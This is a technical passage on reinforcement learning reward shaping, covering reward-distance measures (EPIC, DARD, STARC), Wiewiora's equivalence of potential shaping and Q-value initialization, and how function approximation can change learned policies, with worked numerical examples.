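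Under an order-preserving transformation, all the losses change by the same factor c, so k is 1/c and the bound is ε/c as before. Under a transformation that preserves only the optimum, k has no upper limit. Cutting the loss on the direct route from 4 to 0.5, as in the earlier example, gives k = 8. Computing k requires knowing both rewards, and in reward learning the designer usually doesn't.

This supports the advice of Skalse and colleagues that "it may be prudent to preserve the entire policy order". Muslimani and colleagues add that when an agent learns while deployed, its return during training also matters, so comparing only optimal policies is too narrow.

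The full ranking includes policies that act at random, and their places in it depend on how large the differences in return are. If policies X, Y and Z have returns of 10, 9 and 0 under one reward and 10, 1 and 0 under another, both rewards put the three in the same order, but choosing Y instead of X loses 1 under the first and 9 under the second. A policy that follows X or Z with equal probability has an expected return of 5, so it ranks below Y under the first reward and above Y under the second. When the ranking includes all such mixtures, it determines every difference in return up to a common factor, and the ε/c bound follows from this.

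The advice protects against a reward that doesn't show how bad mistakes are. But it can't ensure that a learner makes fewer mistakes, or makes the same ones under both rewards. It also assumes that the ranking can be preserved exactly, which rarely happens when the reward is estimated from finite data.

### Measuring how far apart two rankings are

To compare rewards that are only roughly equivalent, researchers have built distances that ignore shaping and scale. Such a distance must be zero between reward functions that differ only in shaping or scale, which makes it a pseudometric. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) recommends pseudometrics because they allow this.

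**EPIC** (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which Gleave and colleagues introduced, first replaces each reward function R by

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S and S′ are random states and A is a random action, all drawn independently. If someone has shaped R with a potential Φ, the average reward for leaving s contains −Φ(s), and subtracting it cancels the −Φ(s) in the first term. The average reward for leaving s′ contains −Φ(s′), and adding γ times this average cancels the +γΦ(s′). The last term removes the constant left over.

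EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two resulting functions over a chosen distribution of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which ranges from 0 for perfectly correlated rewards to 1 for exactly opposite ones. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change the correlation, so it doesn't change the distance.

Gleave and colleagues prove that using the optimal policy for reward B in place of the optimal policy for reward A loses at most

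16K · ‖R_A‖₂ · D / (1 − γ)

in return under A. Here D is the EPIC distance, ‖R_A‖₂ is the overall size of the reward, and K is at least 1 and grows when the optimal policies make transitions that the coverage distribution rarely includes. This is a loose bound. With γ = 0.99, a reward of size 1 and a distance of 0.01, it allows a loss of 16 even if K is 1, and in a finite environment with uniform coverage K can be as large as |S|²|A|. It also covers only optimal policies.

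**DARD** (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance) addresses a practical weakness of EPIC, which draws S and S′ independently and so needs the reward for jumps that can't happen, such as a household robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward function has no training data for such jumps, so its values there are close to arbitrary. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) instead draws the next states from a model of the environment. The potential still cancels, and nearly all the transitions are realistic, but the paper gives no regret bound.

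**STARC** (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that also removes S'-redistribution. In the version that Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, use most, one picks any fixed policy π and computes

c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) − Vπ(s) + γVπ(s′)].

Shaping lowers Vπ by exactly Φ, so the potential cancels in c(R), and averaging over next states removes the effect of S'-redistribution. Dividing c(R) by its norm removes the scale. The STARC distance between two rewards is the distance between their normalized versions.

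In the three-state example, choosing the detour as π gives 0 for the two correct actions and −4 and −1.9 for the two mistakes. Adding 0.1 to the reward for the direct route changes −4 to −3.9, and the straight-line distance between the old and new pairs of mistake values, after rescaling, is about 0.01. Reducing the loss on the direct route from 4 to 0.5 instead gives a distance of 0.84, where the maximum is 2. Both changes leave the optimal policy the same, but the STARC distance is much larger for the second because it makes a serious mistake look minor.

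A STARC distance of zero is equivalent to having the same policy ordering, by the characterisation theorem. For distances above zero, Skalse and colleagues prove a bound that covers every pair of policies. If reward 2 ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d,

where d is the distance and U is a constant. So if training on reward 2 improves a policy by that reward's standard, the most it can lose by reward 1's standard is a fixed multiple of d, as a share of the whole range of returns. There is also a bound in the other direction: some pair of policies loses at least a fixed multiple of d. Any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

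Skalse and colleagues show that EPIC has neither property. They extend its upper bound to all pairs of policies, but that bound is relative to the size of the reward function, which can be huge even when the returns of all policies are nearly equal. Large rewards on impossible transitions are enough to cause this. EPIC can also be positive for two rewards that rank policies alike in every environment. One example is the pair from the previous section, where one reward gives 1 for staying and 0.5 for moving, and the other gives the reverse. DARD has a similar problem, because impossible transitions can still influence its last term.

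### What happened when agents trained on these rewards

Gleave and colleagues trained agents to steer a point around a wall to a goal, with nine runs per reward, and measured every agent's return with the true reward. Agents trained on the true reward averaged −5.19. Agents trained on two learned rewards with EPIC distances of 0.036 and 0.069 averaged −5.47 and −5.57, while those trained on two others, with distances of 0.57 and 0.78, averaged −27.3 and −30.7.

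Gleave and colleagues designed a reward that makes the distances misleading. It equals the true reward except near one spot behind the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. With transitions from a random policy as coverage, its distance from the true reward was only 0.017, but agents trained on it averaged −30.4. The bound still holds, because a random policy seldom visits that spot, which makes K large. Mixing in transitions from an expert, which gets around the wall, raised the distance to 0.40.

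The two rewards with the largest distances came from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a method that trains a policy alongside the reward. Those policies did well, averaging −5.43 and −5.05, but new policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards failed. Gleave and colleagues' explanation is that the learned rewards are reasonable on the transitions made by the policy trained alongside them, but not on those made by an untrained policy.

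Wulfe and colleagues test equivalent rewards more directly. They trained agents to reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls and, in a second task called Reacher, to move a robot arm to a target. The training rewards included the true reward, a version with potential shaping, and a "feasible only" reward, which equals the shaped reward on physically possible transitions and is random noise on impossible ones. The table gives each reward's DARD distance from the true reward, with coverage from random actions, and the average true return over five runs with its standard error.

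| Training reward | Distance, balls | Return, balls | Distance, Reacher | Return, Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 9.61 ± 0.41 | 0 | 82.4 ± 1.1 |
| Shaped | 0 | 12.0 ± 0.20 | 0 | 78.4 ± 3.2 |
| Feasible only | 0 | 12.2 ± 0.11 | 0 | 83.4 ± 0.7 |
| Learned by regression | 0.028 | 12.0 ± 0.13 | 0.050 | 82.3 ± 1.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.110 | 10.8 ± 0.13 | 0.064 | 32.8 ± 5.0 |

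In the bouncing-balls task, agents trained on the true reward scored lowest on that reward. Agents trained on the shaped reward, which is at distance zero from the true reward, earned 2.4 more, a difference of about five standard errors. Even agents trained on the reward learned from preferences, the most distant in the table, did better than those trained on the true reward. The agents trained on the shaped reward probably did better because they learned faster, though the way episodes end could also contribute, since these distances don't account for endings.

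For Reacher, the difference between the true and the shaped reward may be chance. The shaped and feasible-only rewards should give an agent the same amounts, because it only makes possible transitions, but their averages differ by 5.0, which is more than the 4.0 between the true and the shaped reward. The two learned rewards show a different limit of the distances. Their DARD distances from the true reward are almost equal, at 0.050 and 0.064, but they gave returns of 82.3 and 32.8 respectively. DARD still ranked them correctly, whereas the EPIC distance was smaller for the worse one (0.165 against 0.182).

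The main STARC experiment didn't involve learning agents. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, and measured how well each distance correlated with the regret between optimal policies. The correlation was 0.856 for STARC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC. This supports STARC as a measure of reward differences, but an agent that stops short of the optimum could behave differently. The distance is also hard to estimate in continuous environments. In Reacher, the estimate was about 0.90 for a randomly shaped copy of a reward, whose true distance is 0, and 1.71 for the exact negative of the reward. Skalse and colleagues attribute the excess to noise that can only add to the estimate. The estimates still ranked the rewards correctly, but estimates like these can't confirm that two rewards are equivalent.

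Distances of this kind can't predict training results in general, because they remove scale and shaping before comparing rewards, while an agent trains on rewards that still include both. Gleave and colleagues chose this deliberately. They wanted to replace the usual test, which is to train an agent on the learned reward and look at the result, because a bad result could come from either the reward or the training. If the distance is near zero and the coverage is good but the agent still performs poorly, the training is the more likely cause.

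### Stricter and looser comparisons

STARC compares rankings in one environment. A stricter distance could require the rankings to be similar under every transition rule, and a looser one could compare only the optimal policies. Defining the stricter distance requires an exact description of which rewards rank policies alike everywhere, including cases like the staying-and-moving pair. Skalse and colleagues describe distances that don't depend on the transition rule, but with weaker guarantees. Both the stricter and the looser distance would still compare rewards, not the results of training on them.

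Muslimani and colleagues' Trajectory Alignment Coefficient compares how a person and a reward function rank a short list of behaviours, and it doesn't need a known true reward. The behaviours are runs or random mixtures of runs, and the reward function ranks them by expected return. Without ties, the coefficient is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree, minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from −1 to 1. In their driving example, a safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked, but a person would probably prefer to stay parked. The rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

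Positive scaling never changes the coefficient, and neither does potential shaping in endless tasks if the runs in each pair share a starting distribution. But a short list of policies contains much less information than the full ranking. Suppose policies X, Y and Z have returns of (10, 9, 0) under one reward and (10, 0, 9) under another. The coefficient is 0.33, so it detects the dangerous swap of Y and Z. If the second set of returns is (10, 1, 0) instead, the coefficient is 1, even though choosing Y over X loses 1 under the first reward and 9 under the second. Adding the half-and-half mixture of X and Z to the list would reveal this difference.

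Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for a small grid task about finding food and water. They counted a choice as correct if agents trained on the chosen reward had a higher task score both over the course of training and at the end, averaged over three algorithms and many settings. Participants chose correctly 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficients. The sample is small, and the task's own score stood in for the expert's ranking, but the study links agreement between rankings to how well agents perform during and after training. The coefficient can help only when the candidates rank the listed runs differently. It would be the same for a plain reward and its shaped version, so a practitioner choosing between those two would have to look at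 how the algorithm learns.

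## When does a learner behave identically under a shaped reward?

For Q-learning with a table of values, potential shaping is equivalent to changing the table's initial values. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves this by comparing two learners. The first starts from a table Q₀(s, a) and receives the shaped reward. The second starts from Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s), where Φ(s) is the potential of state s, and receives the original reward. If both learners get the same experience and use the same step size η, each update changes both tables by the same amount.

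To see why, suppose that the first learner's table is currently Q and the second learner's is Q + Φ. When the agent moves from s to s′, the second learner's TD error is

r + γ maxₐ′[Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)].

Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′, so it can move outside the maximum. This gives

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

which is the first learner's TD error, with the shaping reward included. Both learners add η times this error to their entry for (s, a), so the tables still differ by Φ afterwards. They differed by Φ at the start, so by induction they always do.

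The two learners also choose actions the same way if they use an advantage-based policy, because adding Φ(s) to every action value in s doesn't change the differences between those values. Wiewiora notes that almost all the usual rules for choosing actions are advantage-based. With the same random numbers, the two learners therefore behave identically at every update.

The result extends to other temporal-difference methods. Sarsa, for example, replaces the maximum with the value of the agent's next action, and Φ(s′) separates from that value in the same way. Eligibility traces spread each TD error over recently visited entries, so equal errors still produce equal updates.

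### Three updates by hand

We return to the three-state example, with γ = 0.9, η = 0.5, Φ(A) = 2, Φ(B) = 6 and Φ(G) = 0. The agent goes from A to B, then from B to the exit G, and in the next episode from A to B again. For each step, the table shows the TD error and the change in the action's value for Wiewiora's two learners and for a third learner that gets the plain reward and starts with action values of zero.

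| Transition | Shaped reward, start at 0 | Plain reward, start at Φ | Plain reward, start at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | error 3.4; 0 → 1.7 | error 3.4; 2 → 3.7 | error 0; 0 → 0 |
| B to G | error 4; 0 → 2 | error 4; 6 → 8 | error 10; 0 → 5 |
| A to B | error 3.5; 1.7 → 3.45 | error 3.5; 3.7 → 5.45 | error 4.5; 0 → 2.25 |

In the last row, the shaped learner's error is 3.4 + 0.9 × 2 − 1.7 = 3.5, and the second learner's is 0 + 0.9 × 8 − 3.7 = 3.5.

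The value of going from A straight to the exit hasn't changed yet, so it is 0 for the shaped learner and 2 for the second one. Both learners therefore value going to B 3.45 higher than exiting, and with Boltzmann exploration at temperature 1 they both choose B 97% of the time. For the third learner the difference is 2.25, so it chooses B 90% of the time. The gap in these probabilities is larger after the first update, when the first two learners choose B 85% of the time and the third chooses it 50% of the time.

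Shaping therefore changes a learner's behaviour compared with an unshaped learner that has the same starting values. The theorem shows that this change is exactly the one that raising the unshaped learner's starting values by Φ would cause.

### Why the starting values matter

Starting values can decide whether an agent ever finds the best route. Suppose the agent in the three-state example always takes the action with the highest value and happens to try the direct exit first. With the plain reward and all values starting at zero, the exit's value rises to 2.5 while the value of going to B stays at 0, so the agent takes the direct exit forever.

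Now let the potential be the optimal values, Φ(A) = 9 and Φ(B) = 10. The shaped reward for the direct exit is −4, so its value falls to −2. In the next episode the agent goes to B. The only mistake there, returning to A, also has a negative reward, and the agent soon settles on the detour. By Wiewiora's theorem, an agent with the plain reward would do the same if its table started at 9 for A and 10 for B. With the original potential of 2 and 6, the shaped reward for the direct exit is 3, so the agent keeps taking it.

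Wiewiora cites a more general result by Koenig and Simmons (1996) for tasks where an agent must reach a goal as quickly as possible. If the starting values are below the optimal ones, the agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal even once. In deterministic environments, starting values above the optimal ones reduce this to polynomial time. A potential that is too low can therefore make learning extremely slow.

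It is the sum Q₀ + Φ that matters, so even a perfect potential can fail if Q₀ is wrong for it. Müller and Kudenko study this case in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), using the optimal values as the potential on a 25×25 grid. They argue that the best starting value lies between 0, the shaped value of a correct action, and the value of the least costly mistake. In the three-state example, with mistakes at −4 and −1.9, three starting values lead to different behaviour:

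- From 0, a correct action stays at 0, level with any action the agent hasn't tried. The agent may have to try every mistake before it settles.
- From −1, a correct action rises the first time the agent tries it, and a greedy agent then keeps choosing it.
- From −10, mistakes rise too. If the agent tries the direct exit first, its value goes from −10 to −7 and the agent never tries anything else.

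Müller and Kudenko add that good starting values are hard to choose with a neural network, so they adjust the potential instead. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) points out that adding a constant to every reward also acts like a change in starting values.

The influence of a starting value fades as the learner gains experience. After n updates, an entry retains a fraction (1 − η)ⁿ of its own starting value, or 3% after five updates with η = 0.5, although the starting values of other states can still affect it through bootstrapping. Because shaping is equivalent to starting with the potential in the table, its effect fades in the same way, even though the agent receives shaping rewards at every step. Wiewiora concludes that in an environment with discrete states, designers should put the potential into the initial table and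 leave the reward unchanged.

### From tables to neural networks

When a model Q_θ with adjustable parameters θ replaces the table, most of the algebra still works. Training on the shaped reward changes the parameters by

θ ← θ + ηδ∇Q_θ(s, a),

where ∇Q_θ is the gradient with respect to θ and the TD error is

δ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ Q_θ(s′, a′) − Q_θ(s, a).

Another learner gets the original reward but computes its action values as Q_θ(s, a) + Φ(s), where Φ stays fixed during training. Its TD error is again δ, by the same step as in the table. Its gradient is also the same, because Φ doesn't depend on θ. So if the two learners start from the same parameters, they make the same updates to θ.

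This holds for any differentiable model, including a deep network. It also holds if the learner reuses stored transitions, or if it bootstraps from a delayed copy of the network, as long as that copy gets the same offset Φ. It also holds for optimisers that adapt their step sizes to past gradients, since the two learners have the same gradients throughout.

*Reinforcement Learning for Classical Planning* (Gehring, Asai and colleagues, 2021) uses this relation to build on existing planning heuristics, which are quick estimates of how many steps remain to the goal. It turns a heuristic into a potential, so a network trained on the shaped reward learns the difference between the optimal value and the potential. That difference is small only if the two are in the same units. With a reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.99, a state 100 steps from the goal has a value of about −63. A potential of −100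 would leave the network a correction of 37 to learn even though the heuristic was exactly right, so the paper discounts the heuristic before using it as a potential.

Brugnara, Valentini and Micheli (2025), in *Exploiting Symbolic Heuristics for the Synthesis of Domain-Specific Temporal Planning Guidance*, add the heuristic to the network's output instead of changing the reward. Citing Gehring and colleagues, they say this is equivalent to adding a potential-dependent term to the reward. In three planning domains, networks with the heuristic added learned faster than networks that had to learn the whole value function, and generally let the planner solve more problems. This supports the idea that shaping with a good potential helps, but the comparison isn't exact. For example, under one of the two reward schemes, Brugnara and colleagues widened the network's output range from [−1, 1] to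 [−2, 1] so that it could correct the heuristic.

**A fixed offset and new starting weights usually train a network differently.** In a table, it makes no difference whether Φ is a separate term or part of the initial entries. For a network example, suppose a model with a single parameter θ outputs θ². The total is 4 with θ = 1 and a fixed offset of 3, and also with θ = 2 and no offset. But the gradient is 2θ, so it is 2 in the first case and 4 in the second. After one update with a TD error of 1 and η = 0.1, the first total is 1.2² + 3 = 4.44 and the second is 2.4² = 5.76.

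New starting weights can have the same effect as the offset only if the model can represent Q_θ + Φ and its gradients don't depend on the weights. Linear models meet the second condition. They compute Q(s, a) = w · x(s, a) from a fixed list of features x(s, a), so the gradient is always x(s, a). If some weights u give u · x(s, a) = Φ(s) for every state and action, an unshaped learner that starts from w + u will make the same updates as a shaped learner that starts from w. A table is the special case with one feature for each state-action pair. Even in a linear model, weight decay breaks this equivalence because it shrinks u along with w, whereas it doesn't change a fixed offset, which is not part of the weights.

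This explains why other authors limit Wiewiora's result. *Reinforcement Learning* states it only for tables, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) warns against asserting it without qualification for nonlinear models. For a deep network, shaping is exactly equivalent to adding a fixed offset, but generally not to changing the initial weights.

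### Actor-critic methods

As noted earlier, the potential cancels out of an actor-critic learner's TD errors if the critic holds V(s) − Φ(s) under the shaped reward instead of V(s). The shaped TD error is then

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

which is the plain TD error. PPO usually judges actions by generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which adds up the TD errors from step t onwards:

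Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. Since the TD errors are equal, Khabibullaev and Dandekar note that the advantage estimates are equal too, and this is true for any λ. The actor therefore gets the same update under both rewards.

The critic's update is also the same if the designer computes the shaped critic as V_θ(s) − Φ(s), with Φ fixed. The critic's output and its training target are then both lower by Φ(s) than under the plain reward, so the error between them doesn't change, and the training run is exactly the same.

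Normally the critic starts without the −Φ term. The shaped run then matches a run on the plain reward whose critic has +Φ added to it, in line with the result for action values. Until the critic learns to compensate, the advantage estimates contain an extra

−Φ(sₜ) + γ(1 − λ)[Φ(sₜ₊₁) + γλΦ(sₜ₊₂) + (γλ)²Φ(sₜ₊₃) + …],

assuming that the potential is zero at the end of the episode. With λ = 1, only −Φ(sₜ) remains. It is the same for every action, so on average it doesn't favour any of them. With λ below 1, the extra depends on where the agent goes next.

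In the lava grid, with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, stepping into the lava halfway to the goal adds the whole shaping reward of 0.5 to the advantage estimate, while wandering around at the same distance adds only about 0.08. An untrained critic can therefore make lava look better than staying alive, although these figures ignore reward normalisation. If the critic had the −Φ term, both additions would be zero.

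### What breaks the equivalence

**Reward clipping.** Some training code limits each reward to a fixed range, such as −1 to 1. In the three-state example, this changes the plain rewards for the direct exit, A to B and B to G from 5, 0 and 10 to 1, 0 and 1. The direct route then returns 1 and the detour 0.9. With the original potential, the shaped rewards for the same transitions are 3, 3.4 and 4, which all become 1, so the direct route returns 1 and the detour 1.9. Clipping therefore gives the two learners different optimal policies.

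The order of clipping and shaping matters. If the code clips the plain reward before adding the shaping reward, the equivalence holds, although the clipping makes both learners prefer the direct route. Clipping TD errors or gradients also preserves the equivalence, because these are already equal for the two matched learners.

**Reward normalisation.** If both learners divide their rewards by the same constant σ, the only change is that the matching offset becomes Φ/σ. But training software usually estimates σ from the rewards received so far, as it did in the lava experiment. Shaping changes those rewards, so the two learners end up with different divisors, which also change during training.

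**Episode endings.** Learners treat the value of a terminal state as 0, so the equivalence holds only if Φ is 0 there. If Φ were 50 at the exit, the shaped learner would match a plain learner that always values the exit at 50 instead of 0.

Suppose the code treats a time limit as a real ending instead of bootstrapping from the last state, and the limit is reached just as the agent arrives in B. The shaping reward contains γΦ(B) = 5.4, but there is no bootstrapped value with a −Φ(B) term to cancel it, so the shaped TD error is 5.4 higher than the plain one. If the designer supplies a value estimate v for the last state s in the plain learner, the shaped learner must use v − Φ(s) to match it.

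**Action rules that use absolute values.** *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data* (2020) notes that these proofs require an advantage-based policy. Suppose an agent chose each action with probability proportional to that action's value. After the first update in the table above, the shaped learner's values in A are 1.7 for going to B and 0 for the exit, so it would always go to B. The matched plain learner's values are 3.7 and 2, so it would go to B 65% of the time.

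Comparing values between states causes the same problem, because Φ differs from state to state. The planner of Brugnara and colleagues compares many states to choose which to explore next, so it first adds the heuristic term back to the network's output for each state.

**Potentials that change during training.** *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk et al., 2025) uses the agent's current value estimate as the potential. A learner shaped this way matches a plain learner whose offset changes during training, so no single choice of starting values can reproduce its behavior.

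Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways for code to update the shaping rewards of stored transitions when reusing them. Recomputing only Φ(s′) causes the mismatch between old and new potentials described earlier. If the code recomputes both Φ(s) and Φ(s′), the reward at any moment is ordinary potential shaping, but the learner trains on a series of different shaped rewards instead of one.

**Rounding.** The proofs assume exact arithmetic. A 32-bit floating-point number near one million is accurate only to about 0.06, so a very large potential can erase small differences between action values. Even smaller rounding errors can eventually make two runs choose different actions, and the runs then learn from different experience.

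Wiewiora left to future research the case where the agent has only a restricted representation of the state. Two states with different potentials may then share a table entry, and no starting value for that entry can equal both potentials. Shaping can still use both, because the designer computes the reward outside the agent. Wiewiora suggested that shaping might benefit such an agent. The fixed-offset result still applies, but the offset now contains information that the agent's model may be unable to represent.

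## How can function approximation change the learned policy?

Shaping can make an agent choose a different action even when it has unlimited data and its model fits that data as closely as it can. Shaping lowers the exact values of all actions in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the differences between them don't change. But if the model can't lower its estimates equally, a different action can end up with the highest estimate.

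### A model with one parameter

Suppose there is one state and two actions, each of which ends the episode. The first action earns a reward of 1 and the second earns 2. The agent estimates their values with the linear model Q = w·x, where w is the only parameter and the feature x is 2 for the first action and 1 for the second.

This model always gives the first action twice the value of the second. The least-squares fit minimises (2w − 1)² + (w − 2)², which gives w = 0.8. The learned values are 1.6 and 0.8, so the agent picks the first action, which is the worse one. More data can't help, because the fit already uses the exact rewards. Changing how often each action appears in the data changes w but keeps it positive, and any positive w ranks the first action higher.

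Now let the potential be 3 in this state and 0 at the end of the episode. Shaping subtracts 3 from both rewards, which become −2 and −1. The fit gives w = −1, which matches both rewards exactly, so the agent picks the second action. The table shows the result for four potentials.

| Potential | Rewards after shaping | w | Learned values | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4 and 5 | 2.6 | 5.2 and 2.6 | first (worse) |
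| 0 | 1 and 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 and 0.8 | first (worse) |
| 2 | −1 and 0 | −0.4 | −0.8 and −0.4 | second (better) |
| 3 | −2 and −1 | −1 | −2 and −1 | second (better) |

The potential subtracts the same amount from both actions' rewards, so it contains no information about which action is better. It helps only because this model happens to fit the shaped rewards better. If the first action earned 2 and the second earned 1, the plain reward would give w = 1 and the right choice, but shaping with Φ = 3 would give w = −0.8 and the wrong choice.

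The model goes wrong because it can't represent a constant offset. With an intercept, Q = w·x + c, it fits both rewards exactly with or without shaping. In both cases w is −1, and only c changes, from 3 to 0.

### Linear temporal-difference learning

The same thing happens in longer tasks, where the agent learns by bootstrapping. Take the linear model Q(s, a) = w · x(s, a) again, and suppose the agent is evaluating a fixed policy. On average, temporal-difference learning stops changing the weights when

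E[x(s, a) · (r + γ w · x(s′, a′) − w · x(s, a))] = 0,

where a′ is the policy's next action and the features are zero once the episode has ended. In other words, the TD error no longer has any correlation with the features. Collecting the terms that contain w gives the fixed-point equation Aw = b, with

A = E[x(s, a)(x(s, a) − γx(s′, a′))ᵀ] and b = E[x(s, a) r].

Shaping doesn't change A, which contains no rewards. It adds E[x(s, a)(γΦ(s′) − Φ(s))] to b. If A is invertible, the new solution is therefore w − u, where u solves

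Au = E[x(s, a)(Φ(s) − γΦ(s′))].

This is the fixed-point equation for an agent whose only reward is Φ(s) − γΦ(s′). By the telescoping argument, every action in state s has an exact value of Φ(s) under that reward. So u · x(s, a) is the model's approximation of the potential, which we can write as Φ̂(s, a). If Q̂ is what the agent learns from the plain reward, it learns Q̂ − Φ̂ from the shaped one. The difference between two actions a and b in the same state becomes

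[Q̂(s, a) − Q̂(s, b)] − [Φ̂(s, a) − Φ̂(s, b)].

If Φ lies in the span of the features, the weights u reproduce it exactly, so Φ̂(s, a) equals Φ(s) for every state and action. The second bracket is then zero, and the agent makes the same choices as before. Otherwise, Φ̂ can differ between actions, even though Φ doesn't. In the one-parameter example, the model approximates the potential of 3 as 3.6 for the first action and 1.8 for the second. Subtracting these from 1.6 and 0.8 gives the learned values of −2 and −1.

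The error in the shaped values is the error in Q̂ minus the error in Φ̂, so shaping helps where the two errors are similar and hurts where they have opposite signs. In the example, both errors are +0.6 for the first action and −1.2 for the second, so they cancel. With a potential of −3, they add up instead.

Shaping is also harmless for Q-learning when Φ is a linear combination of the features. If u is the weights of that combination and w solves the equation for the plain reward, then w − u solves it for the shaped reward. When Φ lies outside the span of the features, there is no such simple formula, because shaping can change which next action has the highest estimated value, and therefore change the targets.

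### Which potentials make the target easier to fit?

A model trained on the shaped reward must represent V − Φ instead of V, so a potential close to the optimal values usually makes the target easier to fit. In the one-parameter example, the optimal value is 2 and a potential of 2 leads to the right choice, but a potential of 3 is better for that model because it is the only one that makes the fit exact.

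Tang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *SUAF*, give an exact formula for how the error depends on the potential in a related kind of model. Their method estimates the advantages of a fixed policy π. It computes the part due to the immediate reward exactly and approximates the part due to later rewards with k features. The mean squared error is then

γ² ‖(I − Πₖ) C T (Vπ − Φ)‖².

The rightmost term, Vπ − Φ, is the gap between the policy's state values and the potential. T averages this gap over the states that each action may lead to. C then subtracts the average over the policy's actions, and I − Πₖ keeps only the part that the k features can't represent. The error is zero if Φ equals Vπ, but Tang and colleagues point out that finding Vπ requires evaluating the policy first.

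According to this formula, a potential can be far from Vπ and still work well. If Φ is wrong by 50 in every state, C removes the mistake and the error is still zero, but a mistake of 1 can remain if it occurs only in states that some actions lead to and others don't. A poor potential can make the error larger than it would be without shaping. The formula assumes the best possible fit with the k features, so it doesn't directly describe a learner that bootstraps.

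A potential that depends on information the agent can't observe makes the target harder to fit. Suppose the agent in the three-state example can't tell A from B, so it keeps one value for "exit" and one for "move". It applies Q-learning to episodes that start in A, with a random policy choosing each action half the time. These data contain twice as many visits to A as to B.

With the plain reward, the value of exiting settles at (2 × 5 + 10)/3 ≈ 6.7. Moving earns nothing and leads to a state where the agent can exit, so the value of moving is 0.9 × 6.7 = 6. Exiting has the higher value, so the agent exits from A and earns 5.

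With the original potential, Φ(A) = 2 and Φ(B) = 6, the estimated value of exiting is (2 × 3 + 4)/3 ≈ 3.3. The average reward for moving is (2 × 3.4 − 4.2)/3 ≈ 0.87. The agent's value estimate counts this average at every step, so the value of moving settles at 0.87/(1 − 0.9) ≈ 8.7. The agent then moves between A and B forever and earns none of the original reward.

The shaped rewards still rank the policies correctly, with a return of 3 for always exiting and −2 for always moving. The learner gets the ranking wrong because a real loop contains as many moves from A as from B, while the data contain twice as many from A. The bonus of 3.4 for moving from A therefore counts twice as often as the penalty of 4.2 for moving from B. An agent that can tell A from B values the two moves separately and doesn't make this mistake.

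If this agent collected new data with its new policy, it would visit A and B about equally often. The average reward for moving would fall to −0.4, so exiting would look better again. An agent that learns while it acts could therefore keep switching between moving and exiting.

The agents in the lava grid faced a milder version of this problem, because the potential came from the full map and the agents saw only a small window. Khabibullaev and Dandekar note that the potential supplies information the critic lacks, but also makes V − Φ harder to learn from the window alone. They suggest that this difficulty may explain why some runs with the 5×5 view never learned, but they did not test it.

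### Small differences between large values

An agent can choose well with inaccurate action values if they are in the right order. The action gap is the difference between the values of the best and second-best actions in a state. Farahmand (2011), in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, studies tasks with two actions and observes that the agent picks the right one whenever the error in each value is less than half the gap.

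In the one-parameter example, the two actions' values differ by 1, so errors below 0.5 cannot change which action ranks higher. The errors are 0.6 and 1.2 with the plain reward, but 0.2 and 0.4 with a potential of 2. Larger errors can also be harmless if they are the same for both actions.

Shaping doesn't change the exact gaps between action values, but it does change the size of the values themselves. In the earlier planning example (−1 per step, γ = 0.99), a state 100 steps from the goal is worth about −63.4. Wasting one step lowers the return to about −63.8, a gap of 0.37. The model is certain to choose correctly only if its errors stay below 0.18, or 0.3% of the value. If the potential equals the optimal values, the same two actions are worth 0 and −0.37, so the 0.18 limit is half the size of the larger value. A model whose errors are roughly proportional to the size of its targets will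 therefore reverse far more choices without this shaping than with it.

Mistakes also lose little value where the gap is small, and Farahmand uses this to prove a bound on the total loss. The bound assumes that the share of states with a gap between 0 and t is at most a constant times tᶻ, for some z ≥ 0. A large z means that small gaps are rare. If the largest value error is ε, the agent's loss is then at most a constant times ε^(1 + z). With z = 1, halving the error cuts the bound to a quarter. In a random walk along 500 states with γ = 0.95, the value error after k rounds of computation shrank in proportion to γᵏ, while the loss shrank roughly in proportion to γ^(1.85k).

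Small mistakes can still add up when the agent repeats them. Wasting one step in the example above reduces the return by 0.37, but an agent that wastes every step never arrives, and its return is 36.6 lower. The constant in Farahmand's bound accounts for such repetition.

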